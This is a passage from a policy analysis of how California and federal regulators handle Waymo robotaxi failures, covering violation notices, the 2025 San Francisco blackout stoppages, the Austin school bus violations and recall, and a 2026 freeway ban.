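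Groveman told the Los Angeles Times that the DMV will review each incident, investigate if necessary and decide whether the company has to fix anything. If the company can't correct the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit. KTVU reported that severe violations could also lead to what the DMV calls "incremental enforcement actions".

The California DMV's regulation for commercial services makes this difficult. It lists the grounds on which the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a deployment permit, and a record of traffic violations is not among them. The DMV would have to show that the violations fit a broader ground, such as an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. But that ground refers to the risk from "testing", even though it is in the section on commercial deployment, apparently because someone copied it from the rules for test vehicles.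 The DMV can also act immediately against an imminent hazard, without the 30 days' notice it must otherwise give.

Running red lights would probably meet one of these tests. Repeated illegal U-turns on quiet streets might not, even if a human driver who made as many would lose their licence. If the company asked for a hearing, the hearing could consider only the grounds on the list. The DMV has a simpler case against a company for failing to forward a notice than for the driving that led to it, because failing to forward a notice plainly breaks the DMV's rules, which is itself a ground for action.

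### The arguments for and against fining the company

The main argument for the current design is that only the company can correct its software. A ticket may make a human driver more careful, but it does nothing to improve anyone else's driving. Waymo's cars all use the same ADS, so a fault that causes an illegal turn in San Bruno could cause one in Los Angeles the same night. A single update could prevent both. On this view, the state should focus on getting good information to the people who can make that update. Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025) describes the notices as a way for the DMV to assess permits and track the safety of driverless cars.

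Waymo's parking record supports this view too, because nearly $1 million in fines didn't reduce the number of tickets. Fines could also make the DMV's information worse, because a company that has to pay for every notice has more reason to contest it. Officers would then have to spend time defending their observations instead of helping the DMV work out what went wrong.

But the parking record shows only that small, flat fines didn't work. Lawmakers could make fines rise each time a company repeats a violation it already knows about, so that most of the cost would come from failing to fix the problem. Waymo's 577 tickets at North Point Street would have cost about $66,000 at the average rate. If the first had cost $100 and each later one $100 more than the last, the total would have been about $16.7 million. Waymo would have found somewhere else to stop long before the total got that high.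 A real scheme would need a cap and some allowance for fleet size, but the example shows that how a fine increases can matter more than where it starts.

Fines would also let the state penalize violations that are too minor to justify a permit restriction. Currently, the DMV can ask a company to fix a problem, but the only penalty it can impose is to limit the company's service. That is a severe response to a few illegal turns, so the company may reasonably expect no penalty at all. Companies would be more likely to face a modest fine.

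The last argument for fines is fairness. Ting said the bill would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel". A human driver in San Bruno would have received a ticket and, if convicted, a fine and a point on their record. Many people who commented on the police department's post objected to this difference. The state could remove at least part of it by fining the car's owner. California already lets some cities, including San Francisco, use cameras to fine the registered owners of speeding cars, without adding points to anyone's licence.

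California can fine a company and still have it fix its software. The strongest case is for keeping the notice as it is for a first violation, then adding an automatic, rising penalty if the same fault continues after the company has had reasonable time to correct it. The company could then concentrate on the repair, and the DMV would not have to decide each time whether a minor violation deserved a sanction.

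### Relying on the company to deliver the notice

After a traffic stop, the company accused of the violation is responsible for reporting it to the DMV. The Assembly's paper criticized this arrangement in June 2026, saying that police did not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice and had no clear way to check that the company had done so. That criticism applies to a case like San Bruno, where officers pulled the car over. It is less accurate for notices issued without a stop, because the adopted rule requires the officer to send the DMV a copy of those.

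The company also has some control over what the DMV reads, because it enters the contents of the officer's form into the DMV's spreadsheet instead of passing on the form. If the officer wrote that the car "forced a cyclist to swerve" and the company shortened this to "unsafe lane change", the DMV might not notice the difference unless it obtained the original. The spreadsheet has no separate column for the section of the law that the car allegedly broke, so anyone who wanted to count red-light violations would have to search the written descriptions.

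For an ordinary violation, a company is clearly safer forwarding the notice than hiding it. A single notice carries no penalty, while hiding one could put the company's permit at risk, as Cruise's omissions did. The DMV could also learn of a hidden notice from the officer who wrote it or from someone comparing records.

The temptation is greater when the violation is embarrassing or the company is asking for permission to expand. The DMV shouldn't have to rely on another agency to tell it, as it did with Cruise. The simplest improvement would be to have officers send the DMV a copy of every notice, as they already must when they don't make a stop. The company would still have to file its own version, and the DMV could compare the two. This would add a minute or two to an officer's work, since the officer could photograph the form and email it.

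### No public count of notices so far

The California DMV lists the notices among the data it collects under the new rules. But by early December 2026, five months after police gained the power to issue them, there appeared to be no public count of the notices and no public account of how the DMV had responded to any of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether police use the form regularly, or whether a notice has led a company to change its software.

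A total would need careful interpretation even if the DMV published one. The DMV could divide it by the mileage that companies now report, but the resulting rate would depend on how often police saw violations and thought them worth writing up, as well as on how the cars drove. San Bruno has about 50 officers, who may prefer to spend a night on drunk drivers rather than on a form that leads to no fine. A company could have a low rate in a city where police are busy and a high one where they are particularly interested in robotaxis.

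The most prominent violations of the autumn don't reveal much about the notice either. In November 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came dangerously close to a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic, then appeared to try to pass it. Officers at the scene had the power to issue a notice marked for priority review, but Maxwell's report, which explains the new procedure, doesn't mention one, and the highway patrol had not commented. Paoletto reported that the DMV cited this incident, along with another on a Bay Area freeway, when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Her article doesn't mention a notice in either case, and the DMV did not need one to impose the ban.

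## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: failures that are not crashes

Companies have to tell NHTSA about crashes, but a driverless car can also do a lot of harm by standing still. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Over the next 11 hours, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, sometimes in front of emergency crews. The federal order did not require Waymo to report these stops because they were not crashes. Police in California could not yet issue notices of noncompliance.

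### Why dark traffic lights stopped the cars

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Sometimes the ADS asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer, which usually comes quickly.

Waymo (2026) described what went wrong in a filing with the state's utilities commission (CPUC). The first signals went dark about noon, and for several hours the cars had few problems with them. Around 3 p.m. the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. By 5 p.m. the cars were sending the assistants far more requests than usual, and the assistants fell behind. Cars sat at dark junctions waiting for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service about 5:55 p.m. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots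 in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose a team of assistants can answer 100 requests a minute. Most cars hardly wait if 90 requests arrive each minute, but if 110 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour it reaches 300 cars, and a car joining it waits about three minutes. The waiting cars also block other traffic, which can cause more cars to stop.

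Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco. That is one for every 12 of the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the blacked-out area that day, and they also had to help Waymo's cars in other cities. Waymo would not tell the city its ratio of remote staff to cars. Markey (2026), a US senator, investigated remote assistance and found that companies' standards and qualifications for this work varied widely. In March 2026, he urged NHTSA to investigate it too.

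The cars' cautious waiting at broken traffic lights mattered on December 20 because hundreds of them were using the same ADS and depending on the same small group of people. On an ordinary day, a short wait at one broken light would hardly matter.

Gizmodo reported that Waymo called the blackout a "unique challenge" and said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is good evidence that the ADS could usually handle a dark signal, but the total may include cars that blocked a junction for a long time before crossing. The head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre told Axios that "California loses power all the time," rejecting the idea that the event was a rare exception (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

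Waymo has since made two main technical changes. Staff now get an internal alert when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can step in earlier. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they ask for help less often. Waymo told the city that it had also improved training for its emergency hotline staff and started sorting problems by urgency.

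These changes should help in another power cut. They may help less in an earthquake, when cars might need help because of rubble, closed roads or a failing phone network, and the assistants could be overwhelmed again. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

### Blocked emergency crews and a 53-minute hold

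San Francisco's dispatchers noticed the problem almost immediately. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive directly, which most emergency workers can't do. He got through right away and asked for the cars to come off the streets.

City supervisors held a hearing about the blackout on March 2, 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported afterwards that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of them.

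Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo. The company agreed that moving its cars should not be their job. Its representatives apologized, and one, Sam Cooper, said the delay in setting up clear communication with the city was unacceptable.

### How the number of stops became public

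At a CPUC conference on January 9, officials asked Waymo how many cars had stalled. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), its representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but declined to give a total or a timeline, citing trade secrets. A judge reprimanded Waymo for the refusal. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed the figure, 1,593, in its filing. It called the disclosure voluntary and said it would continue to claim confidentiality for stoppage data in its quarterly reports to the CPUC.

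California already had a rule that covered these failures. In a 2024 decision, the CPUC defined a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help, such as from a remote assistant. The public learned the total for December 20 only because the event was notorious enough for officials to keep asking.

The total counts stops, not cars, although the transportation authority's summary says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The 829 cars averaged nearly two stops each. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that a car might have been stuck at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. It also said that nobody can be certain a car needed help without reviewing each stop by hand. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

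The more serious gap is that Waymo didn't say how long the stops lasted, though the CPUC had asked this directly and the supervisors asked again in March. The total would be 1,593 whether nearly all the stops lasted three minutes, which would have been mostly a nuisance, or a hundred of them lasted an hour, which would have closed streets across the city.

By June 2026, the DMV had taken no formal action against Waymo over the blackout. Waymo had told the CPUC in January that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rule review.

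### The stoppages that San Francisco counted in 2023

San Francisco had complained about stationary robotaxis long before the blackout. In its January 2023 objection to Waymo's plans, the county transportation authority described cars that had blocked traffic lanes for a few minutes to several hours.

The authority thought the 911 calls and other reports it had collected covered only a fraction of the stops. Most of them came from late at night, when few people were around to notice a stationary car, and many who did notice would not have thought to call 911. The reported stops were concentrated downtown, at junctions, on bus and bicycle routes, and on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes happened. This pattern may partly reflect where people were most likely to see a stalled car.

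Activists caused some of the 2023 stops by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. A count based on emergency calls can't reliably separate these stops from real failures. The companies' records could have, but according to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV did not require reports of such stops and knew about them only from social media and the news.

### What an immobilization report contains

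The rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 require companies to report every "vehicle immobilization". This happens when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane on a public road, can't continue driving itself, and needs somebody to retrieve or drive it, at the scene or remotely.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies this duty to commercial robotaxis and takes the contents of the report from the rules for test vehicles. In the January 2026 draft of those rules, the California DMV listed the following fields:

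- the date and time;
- the location, as coordinates to four decimal places;
- the licence plate or vehicle identification number;
- the road's speed limit;
- how many minutes the vehicle stood still before a person drove it;
- what the company tried before that, such as remote assistance;
- how the vehicle was finally removed, for example by a first responder, a company employee or a tow truck;
- whether it blocked an active emergency vehicle, or a police or fire station;
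- whether it interfered with the scene of an emergency;
- whether it stopped on rail tracks;
- whether other vehicles from the same company were also immobilized and blocking a lane within 50 metres.

The field for minutes stopped covers information that Waymo would not give the supervisors. The last field would help an official spot a failure that affects several cars at once. But no field records why the vehicle stopped, so a car that a protester disabled with a cone could look much the same in the spreadsheet as one with a software fault, unless the DMV asks for more information.

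Companies with a commercial service report to the DMV once a quarter, and those testing without a driver report once a month. If a robotaxi blocks a fire station on July 1, the DMV may not receive the report until September 30. Mileage reports are due on the same quarterly dates.

In urgent cases, the DMV can send the company a "preliminary information notice" asking for video, the software version and a list of similar incidents. It can do so based on a credible report from another agency, the public or a public website. The DMV may therefore still learn of a stalled car from social media, but the company now has to answer the DMV's questions and can lose its permit if it doesn't.

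### Most of the blackout stops would still go unreported

If the blackout happened again, Waymo would have to include at most 63 of the 1,593 stops (about 4%) in its immobilization report. In the other stops, the car eventually drove on without a person at the controls, so they don't meet the definition. Some of the 63 might not meet it either, because Waymo's total for manual retrievals includes cars parked out of the flow of traffic.

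The length of a stop doesn't affect whether a car counts as immobilized under the rule. A car that an employee drives away after three minutes counts, but one that blocks a junction for 40 minutes until a remote assistant answers does not. Nor does a car that delays an ambulance and then moves off by itself. The report has a field for blocking an emergency vehicle, but the company doesn't have to fill it in if nobody drove the car. A company could reduce its reported total by waiting longer before sending anyone out.

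The narrow definition is defensible because it is easy to establish whether a person drove the car, while a count of all long stops would include a lot of ordinary traffic. The DMV could keep this definition and add stops that block an emergency vehicle and stops in a travel lane that last longer than, say, ten minutes. Alternatively, the CPUC could publish the broader count it already collects, though Waymo opposes this.

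### The 30-second hotline and the two-minute geofence

California's new rules for dealing with emergency crews also took effect on July 1, 2026. A robotaxi company must keep a dedicated phone line open whenever its vehicles are on public roads, with enough staff to answer calls within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must know what the vehicle is doing. An emergency worker standing next to the car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice link. The staff must be able to move the car as the worker directs, or let the worker move it.

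The dispatcher's 53-minute wait on December 20 was more than 100 times the new limit. But the limit covers only answering the call. The rules set no deadline for moving the car, or for assistants to answer requests from the cars themselves, which is where the backlog began. A company has to describe its response times when it applies for a permit, but it could answer every dispatcher promptly and still leave hundreds of cars waiting.

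The other new tool is an emergency geofencing message. An emergency official sends the company a location and a duration, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The deadline applies only to sending the instruction, though people often describe it as a deadline for clearing the area. A car stuck in traffic could take much longer to get out.

An earlier draft would have prohibited autonomous vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message let them back in. Some commenters objected that this went beyond the 2024 law, and the California DMV agreed and changed the wording. In its announcement of the rules, which is stricter than the final text, the DMV said that vehicles inside the area must exit, that no others may enter, and that a company whose vehicles do not comply could have its permit restricted or suspended.

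A city also has to prepare before an emergency. After an official tells a company that they want to send it geofencing messages, the company has 30 business days to explain how, so a fire department that first asks during a disaster may be too late.

Geofencing should work well around a single burning building, but it might not have helped on December 20, when the affected area was nearly a third of the city. An order to leave would have sent hundreds of cars through dark intersections at once, and each might have sent a request for help. For an event that large, it may be safer to have the cars park out of the way.

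### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, seven months after the blackout, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. In the letter, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He noted that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews can face fines and even jail.

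Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". In safety engineering, a functional insufficiency means that the design can't cope with a situation, even though the system may be working as its designers intended. A company therefore can't excuse the behaviour by showing that nothing in the car was broken.

The letter named no companies or incidents. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentioned a Waymo in Dallas that partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in late May. A video showed a Waymo in Austin blocking a street that first responders were trying to use during a mass shooting, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

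NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter set no technical requirement or penalty and didn't require companies to report future cases of interference, although The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* called it a directive. On enforcement, NHTSA said only that it would keep using its powers against developers that did not deal with significant safety concerns.

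Waymo did not immediately comment on the letter. There appears to be no public account of what any company proposed at the meetings, so it is hard to tell whether the letter changed anything.

NHTSA has also started work on binding rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Morrison said in an interview that the agency would ask for public comment on the "behavioral competencies" a driverless vehicle should have, along with tests to measure them. He wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the announcement that accompanied the letter, said the agency was also drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

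Federal vehicle standards have to be objective, so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its vehicle passes. Some of the problems in the letter suit such a standard, since a track test could show whether a car stops for a flare or pulls aside for a fire truck. The San Francisco failure would be much harder to test for. Most of the cars could cross an intersection with its signals out, and the failure occurred because too many of them requested help at once, so every car in the fleet could pass a single-vehicle test without the problem appearing.

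## School buses in Austin: repeated violations and a software recall

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, at least 26 times. None of the cars hit anyone, so the federal crash-reporting order did not require Waymo to report these violations. They became public because Austin's school district had cameras on its buses.

A US school bus has flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the driver's side while children get on or off. Texas drivers must stop for these signals and wait until the bus driver turns them off, because children may be crossing the road where an approaching driver can't see them.

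### How the district found the violations

The first case to draw attention happened in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, when a driverless Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

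The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The footage showed violations going back to the first week of classes in August. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo, so the district might never have learned of the violations without the cameras.

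The district had installed the cameras to catch human drivers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have had them since 2024. It also reports that drivers of all kinds now pass the buses illegally just over 7,000 times a year, down from at least 10,000. The district's transportation director attributes the decline to fewer repeat offenders.

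Under a city ordinance, the ticket goes to the vehicle's registered owner (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*), so the system doesn't need to identify a driver. Waymo received its tickets by post, like any other owner. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo paid every one on time, which he took as proof that the company knew what its cars were doing.

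Waymo told NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its own monitoring had also picked up a car driving past a school bus on September 22, the day of the Atlanta incident. The report did not name the city. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events. The company did not have to tell NHTSA about that rise at the time unless it decided that the cause was a safety defect.

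### From the first fix to the recall

On October 30, Waymo decided to send its cars a hotfix, a software change outside the normal release schedule. It began installing the change on November 5 and wrote to Austin ISD that day to say that software updates were in place. It finished the installation on November 17.

Austin ISD's lawyers replied on November 20 in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district had by then recorded 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

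Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop service at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A Waymo safety board decided on December 2 to conduct a recall. The company announced the decision that Friday and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. By then, the new software had been on every car for more than three weeks.

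Waymo stated in the filing that it had fixed every car by November 17. Anyone with evidence of a later violation could then question whether the fix had worked. Austin ISD already had such evidence, because its cameras had recorded another violation on December 1.

Meanwhile, NHTSA used its investigative powers to request much more than the crash-reporting order requires. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated December 3, covers violations that were not reportable as crashes. For each one, Waymo had to explain the software's decision and supply video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it. The agency also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

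### Why the cars drove on

Waymo traced the fault to a feature meant to keep the ADS from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

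The hotfix reordered the cars' priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on came before getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo did not describe the hotfix's other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

This explanation doesn't account for everything the district reported. Waymo connected 12 citations to the fault, all for events between September 25 and November 14. Austin ISD alone had recorded 19 violations by November 14, so at least seven either had another cause or were ones Waymo had not connected to the fault. The earliest violation came in the first week of classes, about a month before Waymo installed the August release on most of its cars. The district's transportation director also said some cars had not stopped for the bus at all, rather than stopping and then setting off too soon.

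The hotfix could not have dealt with the cause of a violation on January 12, 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo met an oncoming school bus on East Oltorf Street, a road with no central divider. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

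The car then sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Three human drivers had already passed the bus after the Waymo stopped, a fourth passed it before the assistant replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it.

Up to that point the ADS had done better than any of those drivers, since it had stopped and requested help. It went wrong because it accepted a false answer from the assistant. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered incorrectly. Possible reasons include a poor camera view, a video delay, or a habit of clearing requests quickly. Each would need a different remedy, and none is a fault in the prediction software that Waymo recalled.

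Here human confirmation, which should have made the car safer, reversed a correct decision. A more cautious design would let an assistant keep the car stopped, but would not let one mistaken "No" override signals the car's own sensors could detect. With that design, a robotaxi would sometimes wait behind a bus whose lights had stuck on. In its December request, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria the ADS and its assistants used to decide whether a car could proceed.

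### Violations before and after the fix

In November, Waymo told the television station KXAN that it had identified the problem of cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district's records are a rough test of how well the fix worked. Its letter divides the first 19 violations at November 5. CBS News reported the 20th citation on December 1, the district counted 24 by mid-January, and The Texas Tribune reported 25 in early March. The NTSB lists one violation on January 14, which would be the 25th, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports another on March 25.

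| Period | State of the software fix | Known violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 5, 2025 | Not yet installed, or only just begun | 14 |
| November 6 to 17, 2025 | Reaching the fleet in stages | 5 |
| November 18, 2025 to January 14, 2026 | On every car | 6 |
| January 15 to March 25, 2026 | On every car | 1 |

The five violations in the second period show that Waymo's letter of November 5 was too reassuring. The cars involved may not have received the fix yet, so the violations don't prove that it failed.

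The third period is more damaging to Waymo. The first 11 weeks had 14 violations, or about 1.3 a week. The eight weeks from mid-November to mid-January had six, but the Thanksgiving and winter holidays took up about three of those weeks, so the rate was still a little over one per week of school. With such small numbers, chance could hide a real improvement, but the Austin data show no visible sign that the November update reduced violations much.

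The big drop in violations came after mid-January, with only one known in the next ten weeks, and it isn't clear why. In early December, the district had lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers so it could collect data in a four-hour test with two of its cars. More violations followed within weeks, so if the test helped, it took some time. Waymo may also have changed its instructions to remote assistants after January 12, but it has not said so publicly.

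As with crashes, calculating a violation rate requires a measure of exposure, here the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus. At 1.5 violations a week, the rate would be 1.5% if the cars encountered 100 stopped buses a week in Austin and 0.15% if they encountered 1,000. The actual number does not appear to be public.

The cameras cover only one district's buses, and nobody knows how many violations happened in places without them. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six violations. Los Angeles Unified told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, while other districts did not reply. A district could have no documented incidents because driverless cars always stop for its buses or because it doesn't film passing cars.

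### Waymo's refusal to stop service at bus times

Waymo rejected the district's request to stay off the roads for about eight hours each school day. Pickford said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. The district repeated the request after the January violations and said it was considering legal action, but it had no power to order a pause. Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017. The state planned to start requiring companies to get authorization for driverless passenger service only at the end of May 2026.

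The district could keep sending tickets, but 25 tickets at $300 each come to only $7,500. Pickford said human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, since one person may meet a stopped bus only occasionally, while the same ADS meets them all over the city every school day. Still, tickets are supposed to change behaviour, and these did so slowly if at all. NHTSA had asked about a pause in November but did not order one. Austin ISD lacked the power to restrict a company's hours, which California's DMV has had since April 2026.

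Waymo defended itself mainly by citing its overall record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, he added that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident it was safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026).

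The pedestrian figure is relevant to whether Waymo should have paused. If its passengers had switched to human-driven cars at the busiest times of day, and those cars injure pedestrians more often than Waymo's, a pause might have caused more injuries than it prevented. Waymo could have made this case with numbers. It could also have considered a narrower measure, such as routing its cars away from streets where buses were due to stop.

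But an average over all driving can't show whether a car handles one rare situation properly. At two million miles a week, the fleet covers about 200 million miles in two years. If the school bus fault injured one child in that time, Waymo's overall injury rate would hardly change, and the company could still truthfully claim a far better record than human drivers. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* sets Waymo's statement about pedestrian injuries beside its refusal to stand down.

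The lack of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Drivers who pass a stopped bus usually don't hit a child. Statistically, 26 violations without a collision are compatible with a risk as high as one in nine per violation. The real risk is surely much lower, but the record is too short to show how low. Waymo argued in its recall report that the sensors the ADS uses to avoid pedestrians kept working while a car drove past a bus. That probably reduces the danger, but passing the bus still leaves less room for error when a child steps out from in front of it.

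Peña's claim that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers around school buses would be a direct answer to the district's complaint, but Waymo has not published the evidence for it. The company's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but Waymo left those rates out of its filing.

The same cameras record every driver in Austin, so Waymo can be roughly compared with the rest. Just over 7,000 violations a year is about 190 per school week, and Waymo was responsible for about 1.5 of those, or 0.8%. Its cars did slightly better than other drivers if they made up 1% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but about eight times worse if they made up 0.1%. Waymo probably had no more than a few hundred cars in a city of nearly a million people, so its share of the traffic was probably below 1%, even though each robotaxi drives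 much more than a private car. That is a reason to doubt Peña's claim for the autumn of 2025, though the claim may well be true of Waymo's cars since then.

### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, the day the NTSB opened its school bus investigation, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California. The car was within two blocks of an elementary school during morning drop-off. The child, heading towards the school, ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary*. The child had minor injuries and did not go to hospital.

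This time NHTSA heard about the crash from Waymo rather than from a journalist. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the company told the agency on the day it happened. Waymo submitted its crash report on January 28, at the five-day limit, and NHTSA opened an investigation that day. The report was mandatory because the car had struck and injured a pedestrian.

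| | School bus violations | Santa Monica collision |
|---|---|---|
| How NHTSA learned of it | Media report about Atlanta | Waymo |
| Time from the first known case to an investigation | 25 days from the Atlanta incident; about two months from the first in Austin | 5 days |
| Mandatory crash report | None | Within 5 days |
| Contact with a person | None | One child, with minor injuries |

The collision deserved a prompt investigation. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had been careful enough near a school, including by keeping to the speed limit, and how it behaved after the impact. But any driver might have found it hard to avoid a child running out from behind an SUV, whereas the Austin cars repeatedly broke a clear rule. On November 20, according to the district, a Waymo went by while a student was still in the road. Waymo would have had to file a report, within five days, only if the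 car had touched the student.

Crash reports are a particularly poor way to detect this kind of fault, because a fleet can repeat the same mistake for months before one of its cars hits a child. The report to NHTSA would then cover the collision but not the violations that came before it.

### A second federal investigation in November 2026

On November 6, 2026, almost a year after the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the fix had been adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency closed its original investigation in favour of the new one.

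A recall query can lead NHTSA to press for a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the first one failed. The agency's statement is also hard to interpret because NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A majority could mean 6 incidents out of 10 or 60 out of 100.

It also doesn't match what is publicly known about Austin, where 19 violations came before the fix was complete and seven came after. NHTSA's public summary lists only eight citations from the district. The agency must have counted incidents that the district's cameras did not record, or left out many of the earlier ones. If it is relying on Waymo's own data, those data may include violations in cities where nobody outside the company was checking for them.

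Even if a clear majority of the incidents came after the fix, the cars could still have improved. Suppose NHTSA had found ten incidents in the nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and 15 in the following 50 weeks. The weekly rate would have fallen by nearly three-quarters. The agency asked Waymo for the number of bus encounters in 2025, so it may be able to calculate the rate of incidents per encounter, which the public can't.

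Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is right, it is good evidence of progress in Austin, because at the previous autumn's rate the district would have recorded around 30 violations in the about 20 weeks of school between late March and early November. The lack of citations is weaker evidence about cities whose buses have no cameras, since a company can't receive a camera ticket there however its cars behave.

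The NTSB is still investigating the violations and the Santa Monica collision, and it intends to make safety recommendations. Its work on the January 12 case may explain how a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. By November 2026, more than a year after the first violations, no public agency had published either a full count of the violations or the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars had encountered.

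## Freeway construction zones in 2026: recalls and a permit restriction

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The cars had driven into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times since April, with no reported collision. The ban didn't affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets. It was apparently the first restriction under rules the DMV had adopted that spring.

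### What the DMV can restrict, and on what grounds

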